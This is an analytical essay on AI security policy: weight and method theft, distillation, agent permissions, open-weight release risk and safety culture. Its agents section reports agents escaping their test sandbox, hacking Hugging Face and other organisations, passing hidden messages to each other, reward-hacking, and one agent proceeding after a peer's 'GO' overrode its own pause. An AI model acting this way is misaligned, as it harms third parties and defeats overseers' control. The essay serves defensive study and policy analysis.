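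Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal the methods behind a model and drew up a separate five-level scale for protecting those methods. This scale builds on the one for weights, since a thief who has the weights can work out some of the methods. A company can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods, if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

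The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means telling people only what they need for their own work. If five teams each know a different part of a training recipe, a spy who recruits one researcher learns only that part. The lower security levels are close to what well-run companies already do. For the top two levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe shielded rooms, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

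They expect these levels to hurt productivity more than the same levels do for weights. A company can restrict access to a file without changing how most people spend their day. Protecting an idea requires controlling who talks to whom, and researchers often make progress because they hear about a colleague's problem over lunch.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, someone sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The copy doesn't have the original's weights and is usually worse, but it can pick up some of the original's most valuable abilities for much less than they cost to develop. Whoever owns the copy also decides which safeguards it has. Gekker and colleagues count distillation as a form of model theft.

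A weight module doesn't protect against an attacker who only wants the model's answers, and neither does an output limit. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 32 billion bits, which a 1-megabit-per-second connection can send in less than nine hours. Stealing the weights over the same connection would take three months.

RAND's SL3 measures include a cap on requests per set of credentials, but an attacker can open thousands of accounts under false names. The developer can look for groups of accounts that ask suspiciously similar questions, check customers' identities, or hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training an imitator. All of these make distillation slower and more expensive, but an imitator can still learn from any service good enough to sell. The only complete defence is not to sell access. The standard by Thiergart and colleagues,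 which lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect, is designed mainly for models that a company uses internally.

Accusations of distillation are hard for outsiders to judge. Two models may give similar answers, or one may even claim to be the other, because the web text used to train models now includes a lot of AI-written text. Account records are better evidence, since they can show thousands of linked customers working through one subject after another. But the accuser holds those records and usually has a commercial interest in the outcome. Even good records show only that someone collected the answers, and the accused company can reply that it used them for testing or that they made little difference to its model.

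### Is it worth the cost?

The top levels of protection are very expensive. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars and wants the US government to own them. He explains that companies won't pay for this by themselves because a company bears only a fraction of the harm if its model is stolen, and one that spends heavily on security loses ground to competitors that don't.

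Research would slow down too. According to RAND's researchers, SL4 already requires sacrificing much more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Some of their experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this was neither necessary nor feasible.

Protecting a model's weights is also worth less if an open-weight model will soon match it. A thief would gain only a head start, and the company would have spent billions to protect a lead of a few months. RAND's researchers partly agree, since they see no value in guarding copies of a model that is already public.

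But a few months can matter a great deal. If a model can find security flaws in hospital software, hospitals need that time to fix them. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly worried about a company that has almost automated its own AI research. A thief who took that company's model could use it to build the next one, so the head start might grow instead of shrinking. This depends on a forecast, although OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

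Given the cost, Nevo suggests developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them. He thinks this doesn't slow AI progress by itself. That seems right for research on chips and for small pilot facilities, but less so for a full-size shielded data centre, which costs billions even if nobody ever turns on its strictest controls. It therefore makes sense to pay early for the SL3 measures, which already make theft harder for criminals and insiders, and for the chip features that nobody can add quickly. An SL5 building makes sense only for a model whose theft would be a disaster, and a company that sells access to such a model would still have to worry about distillation.

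## How can AI agents be kept within their permissions?

Sealed hardware and limits on outgoing data protect a model from people who want to copy it. They protect much less against an agent that a company has given a login, a terminal and access to its files. Such an agent can delete a database or break into another company's network without accessing the model's weights.

None of the four research areas from 2018 covered this risk. In the 2026 agenda, experts ranked permissions for agents third in importance. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably doesn't explain the high score. OpenAI disclosed it on July 21, the same month the agenda came out, so the experts had almost certainly voted by then.

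### Why agents are harder to supervise than employees

Companies defend against outsiders and insiders differently. Outsiders can attack in large numbers, but they start with no access, so automated barriers can treat all of them as suspect. Employees need access, but there are few enough of them to vet, supervise and question. Gekker and colleagues argue that agents combine "the hard parts of both", a phrase they take from Shlegeris. An agent needs an employee's access to do its work, and a company may run thousands of agents at once, each working faster than a person can follow.

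Rare failures add up at this scale. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models had been told to hack something, so the rate is weak evidence about agents doing office work, but the review shows that a company can have a serious incident even if nearly every run goes well.

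### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills when agents escaped their isolated environment and got into parts of the company's research network. From there they reached Hugging Face, where, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

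OpenAI gives several causes. Training had rewarded the main model for some kinds of cheating, such as searching for hidden files instead of solving the task. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate, but they had found a way to leave each other messages, and some adopted goals other agents had posted. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards and monitoring it uses elsewhere, and the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws.

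In late May, OpenAI staff saw an agent using the internet without permission, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face breach independently. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the account of what went wrong in training relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

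OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its own review, which it published on 30 July. Three of its models had gained access to three organisations' systems, in incidents going back to April. In the most serious one, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic says the cause was a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment and whose staff co-wrote the 2026 agenda. The models were told they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had managed to contact two of the victims by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

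*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) also names Google and Meta among the companies that have disclosed incidents involving their agents. It is an opinion piece by a security company executive, so it is weaker evidence than a company's own report with dates and causes.

### What a coding agent needs

Most of the ways to restrict an AI agent existed before AI agents did. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that overcharges some of an online shop's customers for delivery. The agent has to read the repository (the program's code and its history) and run the tests (small programs that check whether the main one works).

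The quickest way is to start the agent on the developer's laptop under her own login. It can then do whatever she can do, including reading her e-mail and changing the live website. The alternative is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. Each restriction has a price:

| Task | Narrow permission | What a broad permission would expose | What the narrow one costs |
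|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | This repository only | All the company's programs, and any passwords left in them | The agent can't look up related programs and may guess |
| Change the code | A separate copy, which a person must approve | The live website | Someone has to review each change |
| Run the tests | A temporary machine, wiped afterwards | The developer's files and logins | Time to set up a machine for each task |
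| Install software packages | An approved list, through a monitored connection | The whole internet | Work stops if a package isn't on the list |
| Try out the fix | Invented orders | Customers' names and addresses | Bugs that only real orders trigger stay hidden |

Permission to run the tests is the broadest in the table, though it looks harmless. A test is a program, so an agent that can write and run tests can run anything the machine allows. Telling the agent to run only tests therefore won't help much. The limit has to come from the machine, which should hold nothing valuable and have few connections to other systems.

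Any service that an isolated agent can still reach is part of its containment and needs as much attention as the machine the agent runs on. OpenAI's isolated environments could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service.

### Identities, credentials and logs

If the agent uses the developer's login, the company's records will show that she made every change. If each agent has its own identity, investigators can tell who made each change, and the company can cut off the agent without locking out the developer. The records should also show who started the agent and for what task.

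The agent's credentials should expire soon after the task. If a year-long key leaks into a log file in its first week, a thief has 51 weeks to use it, while a one-hour key would probably have expired before the thief found it. Early expiry protects against theft more than against the agent itself, which can do a lot of damage in an hour unless its credentials are also narrow in scope.

Giving credentials short lifetimes also doesn't help if an attacker can issue new ones. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign attackers stole a signing key and used it to forge access tokens, which a system accepts in place of a password. They took more than 60,000 e-mails from one US agency. Joint guidance from NIST and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains how to protect signing keys, cancel tokens and spot misuse.

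Logs have to be complete, the agent must not be able to edit them, and somebody has to read them in time. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on the tests that led to the break-in. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because it was made in hindsight and OpenAI has improved the software since the breach.

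### When should a person have to approve?

Human approval as a safeguard quickly uses up people's attention. If the coding agent asks for permission 200 times a day and the developer spends 30 seconds on each request, approvals take 100 minutes. With ten agents they would take almost 17 hours, so she would either stop using the agents or approve everything without reading it. NIST compares this fatigue to the way people tire of login prompts on their phones, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese summary of an August 2026 NIST blog post. One idea in the post is to approve a "flight plan" in advance and stop the agent if it leaves the plan.

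It therefore makes sense to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. If the agent deletes its own copy of the code, the developer can restore it in a minute, but she can't take back an e-mail to 10,000 customers or a leaked password. Gekker and colleagues suggest also letting agents take some sensitive steps provisionally, with the system reversing them if a person later rejects them. That would first require working out which steps are reversible and how hard it would be to undo a long chain of them.

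Having a second agent approve actions can fail, as the July incident shows. One agent wrote in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

### Three proposals from the 2026 agenda

Gekker and colleagues want permission frameworks for agents because companies' existing login systems are designed for users with stable jobs and fairly predictable habits. An agent may exist for ten minutes and use the systems of three companies. They suggest giving each agent a temporary identity with permissions for one task, rather than all the permissions of the person who started it. They also want better screens for reviewers, with a short summary of the request and a way to check it against the raw data, since a summary written by the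 agent could leave out the dangerous part.

Some design choices are still open. A company can give the agent a signed pass that every system accepts without further checks, which is fast but makes the pass hard to cancel. Or every system can check with a central server each time, which is slower. Gekker and colleagues think agents might combine the advantages of both, because they work over longer periods than most automated programs and have time for extra checks. They call this whole area "relatively nascent" and say early contributions could be especially valuable. That fits poorly with their own cost-effectiveness score of 0.03, unless the raters thought the work extremely difficult.

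A **risk management framework** that companies can adapt would set out who may expand an agent's permissions and when, throughout the agent's lifecycle. For example, a company would formally review an agent that gained the ability to change live systems or create other agents. The company would also decide in advance how to respond to monitoring alarms, such as by removing some of the agent's access, undoing its changes or shutting it down. It would be able to trace each action to the model version, the permissions in force and the person supervising.

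Nobody knows yet whether such a framework would prevent incidents, because the first project Gekker and colleagues propose is to write a prototype. The framework could become mere paperwork, which they try to avoid by insisting that technical controls enforce every limit. For example, an agent forbidden to touch the customer database would have no login for it.

The third proposal is **threat modelling**, which means working out in advance who might attack a system and how. Here the attacker is an AI system and the target is the infrastructure it runs on. The project would start by listing how AI intruders differ from human ones. An agent can work with copies of itself and try thousands of routes at once without getting tired. But without a person's help, it can't plug in a USB stick, follow an employee through a locked door or read a password in somebody's notebook.

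The catalogue would also distinguish between the kinds of people who might be behind an attack. A dishonest employee could use an agent to do more damage and then blame the agent, while a criminal gang could take one over through prompt injection. Gekker and colleagues also want standard tests of how readily an agent turns to hacking when an ordinary task gets difficult. The July incident is a good reason for these tests, because much of the trouble started with tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved.

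### What standards bodies offer

No official standard for AI agents is finished. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026) reports that experts at IANS, a security research firm, thought OpenAI's report left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt. NIST is doing most of the official work on agent standards.

In February 2026, NIST was still asking basic questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), such as how to identify an agent and whether its identity should be permanent or last for one task. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) gave NIST's first answers as ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity,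 its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to cancel, and people should step in when more is at stake. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles, and a detailed practice guide is still to come.

NIST says that companies can already issue tokens restricted to a narrow purpose and one receiving system. But it warns that modern login software doesn't fix overly broad access by itself. Somebody still has to decide what access each agent needs, as in the example of the online shop.

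On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published the most specific guidance, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The agencies call these agents "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies have had to use for AI since September. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices include machines that are discarded after one use, a short list of permitted connections, and decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. After an incident, the company should check that its monitoring and shutdown systems work before it restarts any agents.

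The agencies also define a new kind of incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's explicit or implicit rules. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this definition excludes harm caused by prompt injection, because the agent is then following an attacker's instructions. Anthropic's cases are harder to classify. The models were told to break into something, with no limits on where to look, but attacking an unrelated company clearly violated an implicit rule.

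Parnes objects that this guidance leaves the victims exposed. The objection seems fair, since the guidance mainly tells AI companies how to contain their own agents. The organisations in Anthropic's report learned of the break-ins from Anthropic, so advice on detecting an intruding agent would be useful too.

### Were the tests just badly set up?

One could conclude from these incidents that AI companies need competent administrators more than they need research, and Anthropic's report supports this. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and other basic mistakes, over an internet connection that should not have been there. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have kept the models off the internet.

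OpenAI's report partly supports this. After the incident, the company measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, which OpenAI already had.

But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. If agents attacked the infrastructure in one run out of 100, the reduction would bring this down to one in 10,000. That would still be about 14 attacks over the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed. A careful administrator can close an open connection but can't fix a flaw that nobody has discovered. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment before relying on it. It rebuilt the affected service in early July, but agents had regained internet access by 8 July.

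Some of the agents' behaviour is also hard to blame on the setup. In all four runs against one company, Anthropic's oldest model recognised that the target was real, but this did not make it stop. Anthropic's newest model did stop once it had evidence that its target was real. This is encouraging, though Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents.

The objection is therefore mostly right about Anthropic's incidents and only partly right about OpenAI's. It is also a weaker argument against permission frameworks than it first appears, because these frameworks largely serve to ensure that known precautions are in place every time. The October guidance tells companies to expect agents to find misconfigurations frequently, and a company that sets up thousands of test machines will eventually misconfigure one. Research is more clearly needed on problems that administrators can't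 solve with existing tools, such as agents that take orders from one another and reviewers who face more requests than they can read.

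## How open should powerful models be?

A company can restrict an AI agent only while it controls the computers the agent runs on. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone with enough chips can build an agent on that model and give it whatever permissions they like. The company can't take the weights back, so it has to judge the risk before most of the evidence is available.

### Degrees of openness

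People speak of "open" and "closed" models, but a developer has more than two options:

| What the developer releases | What outsiders can do with it | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| The idea, as a vague description of a result | Guess at the method | Everything else |
| A paper | Rebuild the system, if they have the skill, data and chips | Details left out of the paper |
| The code | Skip much of the programming | The weights and the data |
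| Access through a service | Use the model at once | Who uses it, for what and for how long |
| The weights | Run, study and alter the model | Almost nothing |
| The weights and the training data | Also check what the model learned from | Almost nothing |

The rows aren't in a strict order of openness, because a paper helps only people who want to build a model and a service helps only people who want to use one. The biggest step is from offering a service to releasing the weights, because the developer then loses control over who uses the model. Releasing the training data as well would let outsiders look for poisoned documents, but it would also show attackers which websites the developer relies on.

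Some developers attach conditions to the use of their model weights. The licence for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires some businesses selling it as a service to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to the news site TechInformed. Criminals will ignore such a condition, although it may restrain competitors.

### What became of the 2018 proposals

Brundage and colleagues proposed, among other things, assessing the risks of a result before publishing it. Computer security researchers already do something like this when they publish proof that a flaw exists but not a finished tool for exploiting it.

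AI researchers have adopted the habit unevenly. In 2019 OpenAI published a small version of its language model GPT-2, then looked for signs of misuse before releasing the largest version nine months later. Of the two teams that studied data poisoning, one released its code and the other did not. Each group made this decision for itself. Brundage and colleagues also imagined institutions that would hold back a discovery until defences were ready and ensure that the discoverers got credit for being first. No such institution has become a normal part of AI publishing.

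Structured access did become normal. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the most capable models in its hacking tests have consistently been closed. Brundage and colleagues had asked whether a provider could tell malicious uses from harmless ones, and whether people without access would soon be able to build the same thing themselves. Researchers can now quantify the answer to the second question.

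Sharing with trusted groups took longer to catch on. The example given in 2018 was that trusted organisations might share AI research on hacking to find flaws. AI companies now do much the same with their models, in programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The 2018 proposal might also have required members to accept inspections by each other or by an outside agency, whereas OpenAI runs Daybreak itself and decides who can join.

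### Who may use Astra for hacking?

The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how finely a provider can grade access. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated the model "Critical" on its cybersecurity scale, which means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

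OpenAI released Astra two days later, but with different limits for different users:

| User | What Astra will do |
|---|---|
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | Refuse a wider range of security requests than usual |
| Ordinary customers | Review code and fix flaws, but not write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) |
| Members of Daybreak Blue, a tier for defenders | Advanced defensive work, once OpenAI extends access to them |
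| A small group of testers | Advanced security work from the start |

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports the limits for ordinary customers, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the stricter treatment of risky accounts. A developer couldn't enforce these distinctions on people who had downloaded the weights.

The grading depends on the model reliably refusing forbidden requests. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden security requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's training therefore failed to stop about one request in 12. OpenAI has other checks, including software that looks for abuse across several conversations. An attacker can reword a request and try again, but each attempt gives the company another chance to notice and close the account.

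OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. Defenders had the same problem with earlier models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them were getting high refusal rates from the leading models, and that in August OpenAI responded with a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for defenders it had vetted. A large bank can probably pass this vetting, but a volunteer who maintains free software may find it harder to prove that she is a defender.

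### What open weights are good for

Hugging Face needed a model without such limits when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Safeguards on closed frontier models blocked its requests for help, so it defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai. This account comes from @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. It is a single case, but it shows that safeguards meant to stop attackers can also block a victim from getting help.

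Open weights also have less obvious advantages. AISI points out that an organisation can run such a model on its own computers, so a hospital could use one without sending patient records to anyone. The supplier can't alter or discontinue the model. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also requires the weights. Researchers who can only query a model through a company's service can't examine its internals, and they may not know whether the company changed it between experiments.

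Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. At $1.19 a run, a small company could test its own network many times, but people planning to break into it could do the same.

Some participants in the 2017 Oxford workshop feared the concentration of power over AI more than any other danger. The argument came up again in July 2026, when the White House hinted that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. As @IT reports, 235 companies signed an open letter against restrictions on open models within about a week. The letter shows that many businesses depend on these models but is poor evidence about their safety. Nvidia, whose chief executive publicised the letter, has a commercial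 interest in open models because it sells chips to people who run them.

Open weights also spread power less than one might expect. RedMonk found that nearly all the largest and most capable open-weight models came from China. A business can keep using a model it has downloaded indefinitely, but it depends on a handful of developers for newer ones, and they can stop releasing weights. Meta, for example, released the weights of its Llama models but not those of Muse Spark.

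### What the developer gives up

A developer that runs a model as a service can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users and, if necessary, withdraw the model. AISI stresses that publishing the weights permanently removes these options, since copies end up on private computers that nobody monitors. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can warn people but can't recall the model.

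The remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse, which has been weak in recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but it usually complied after only a few more attempts. TechInformed reports that when British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive operations. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the gap between open and closed models as far wider in safety than in ability.

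Openness would still be a problem if developers were more careful, because stronger refusals would help only against people who use the model as released. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that anyone with the weights can remove the safety controls. A serious attacker would do that or download a version with the controls already removed.

### The marginal risk test

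Both sides of the debate can produce frightening or reassuring examples, so it helps to ask more narrowly about a release's marginal risk, which is how much it would add to what attackers can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this question into a six-step test and finds that the existing research on misuse is mostly insufficient to answer it.

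Consider one capability, breaking into a company's network, and one release, that of GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

1. **Name the threat.** A criminal gang uses the model to get into the networks of medium-sized companies and steal their data.
2. **Work out the risk without the release.** Such gangs already exist. They can use ordinary hacking tools, older open-weight models, or closed models through stolen accounts.
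3. **List the existing defences.** Companies have software updates, network monitoring and people who respond to alarms, though many use them badly.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of February 2026. AISI also ran a simulated attack in 32 steps on a network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which had been on sale since November 2025, and then stalled. AISI treats its simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer of them. The gang would gain little new ability, but it would escape Anthropic's monitoring and pay roughly half as much.
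5. **Ask how hard the new risk is to defend against.** Companies can run the same model against their own networks and repair what it finds. Those without security staff probably won't.
6. **State the uncertainties.** AISI's simulated network had no defenders, which makes attacks look easier than they are. On the other hand, AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the model, as a determined gang would.

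On this evidence, the release added modest risk. A skilled gang could already do most of what the model can do, and an unskilled one would have a tool that gets stuck partway through an undefended network. The added risk would have been much greater if OpenAI had published Astra's weights in September, because Step 2 would have turned up no model of comparable ability that attackers could run without supervision.

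The test's baseline moves with every release, so small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. If ten models in a row each made successful attacks 10% more common, each would look harmless next to the one before it, but together they would make attacks about 2.6 times as common (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). Testers could avoid this by also comparing each new model with the baseline from a fixed date, such as the start of the year.

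The choice of baseline can also decide the answer in advance. Almost any open-weight release adds little ability compared with closed models already on sale, because open models trail closed ones. So the comparison also has to include the loss of monitoring that comes with releasing the weights.

### How far behind are they?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. An analysis dated 29 May 2026 and listed on its *Open-weight models* page found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the average at three months.

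The lag in hacking ability seems to be somewhat longer. In July, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Barry's more recent *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the older GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, which had come out about six months earlier.

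*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest general figures, from 3 December 2026. They are based on when a closed model first reached each leading open model's score.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
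| AISI, July | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, autumn | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |
| Raschka, December | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 6 months |

Some of the differences come from how people measure the lag. It grows every day until the next open-weight release and then drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later. Raschka also counts from the day a closed model went on sale, when its developer may already have had it for months. Scores on public tests can also overstate a model's ability, because developers know what is in the tests and can train for them.

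It is hard to say whether the gap between open and closed models is growing or shrinking. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 matched a level on long hacking tasks that closed models first reached only in early 2026. But closed models kept a clear lead on the hardest tasks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* puts Kimi K3 "significantly below" the newest closed models. AISI warns that its July figures don't show whether open models will repeat the leaps that two closed models made in April.

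Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a forecast in November that the lag of Chinese models might grow to about nine months, because American export rules were limiting Chinese access to chips and American companies were making distillation harder. For hacking ability, a lag of about six months, give or take a couple, seems a fair working figure.

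### What half a year is worth

Restricting a capability delays its spread by roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, one with similar hacking skills could appear between January and early April 2027, or in June if they are nine months behind. The delay could be longer if the leading open developers keep their next models closed, or shorter if somebody steals or distils a closed one.

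AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and its value depends on how they use it. Suppose a tester uses Astra to find a flaw in hospital software in October, and the maker releases a patch in November. A hospital that installs the patch by Christmas will be protected when an open-weight model able to find the flaw arrives in the spring. A hospital that updates its software only once a year and hasn't yet installed the patch will still be vulnerable, so the lag will only have delayed a break-in.

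This is why restrictions should be paired with access for defenders. If a company locks a capability away from everyone, it delays attackers by half a year without giving defenders a half-year head start. The number of organisations in Daybreak may therefore matter as much as the percentage of requests that Astra refuses. OpenAI says customers with early access to its previous security model used it to speed up their defensive work, though it had a strong incentive to publicise successes.

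Half a year helps much less against other dangers. A software company can fix a flaw in weeks, but nobody can develop a vaccine, test it and distribute it to a whole population in the time it takes an open-weight model to catch up. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would be better if the published version had never learned how.

### Can a model be made safe to publish?

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by researchers from the non-profit group EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested that idea. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which an automatic filter had removed documents about dangerous biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The models trained on the filtered text showed much less knowledge of dangerous biology, and the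 researchers saw no loss in the models' other abilities.

They then tried to put the knowledge back, as an attacker with the weights would, by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 3,000 novels. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had added safeguards after training.

That is a much better result than refusal training can offer, but it has gaps. A filtered model could still use dangerous information in its prompt, so an agent with a search tool might look up what it had never learned. A government laboratory could collect more text than the researchers did. The models were also tiny compared with frontier models.

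Filtering training data will probably also work less well for hacking than for pathogens. Few people need to know how to make a pathogen spread more easily, so a developer can leave that out and lose few customers. But finding a flaw in a program takes the same knowledge as repairing it, and a model that had never read about software flaws would be a poor programmer.

Other researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive retraining. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues simulated an attacker's retraining during training so that the model would learn to withstand it. They reported that their safeguards held through hundreds of steps of hostile training. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi, Wei and colleagues, re-examined such methods and found that fairly small changes to the attack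 could make them fail. Defences against prompt injection have often failed in the same way, but the consequences are worse here because a company can replace a broken defence on its own servers but not in a model it has already published.

Safeguards may not last, but a developer can test what a model could do without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking before the company released its weights in August 2025. Even this version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. Compared with other open-weight models, it was at most slightly more capable in biology and didn't substantially advance the state of the art.

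In practice, this is close to the marginal risk test, and it is more informative than testing a model's refusals. The result still depends on how hard the testers try. A company that wants to publish a model has little reason to look for a method whose success would block publication, and attackers will have years to find better methods.

Outside testers could help with the first problem if they had enough time. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July, which left the British and American testers 11 days. A developer could instead offer a model as a service for several months before publishing the weights. Customers and outside researchers would discover much of what it can do while the developer could still withdraw it. RedMonk reports that waits between announcing a model and releasing its weights have been getting longer, but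 increasingly for commercial reasons rather than safety reviews.

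## Does the culture of AI organisations affect security?

Offering a model as a service before publishing its weights only helps if somebody at the company can cancel publication when the tests go badly. It also requires that someone tells that person in time. Brundage and colleagues called this sort of thing "a culture of responsibility" in 2018. The phrase could mean almost anything, so it helps to define it by facts that an outsider could check:

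- who can stop a launch, and whether they have ever done so
- how long bad news takes to reach someone who can act on it
- what happens to people who report problems
- how often security staff have got a deadline moved

Nuclear regulators already define part of this similarly. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a "safety conscious work environment" in which employees can take safety concerns to their managers or to the regulator without fear of retaliation.

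### The four proposals of 2018

Brundage and colleagues suggested work on education, ethical standards, whistleblowing and the stories people tell about AI. There is little evidence on any of the four. Ethics teaching is easy to start but hard to evaluate, because what matters is how people make decisions under pressure years later.

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the biggest machine learning conferences, began a large trial of ethical standards by requiring authors to describe how their work might affect society. A year later, it replaced the statement with checklist questions. Authors wrote the statements after finishing their research, so the requirement could do little to change what they chose to study.

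Brundage and colleagues saw obvious shortcomings in two familiar stories about AI, the "robot apocalypse" and the "automation boon", and suggested "dual-use" as a possible alternative. Specialists use the term, but it is hard to see how anyone would test whether it has prevented an attack.

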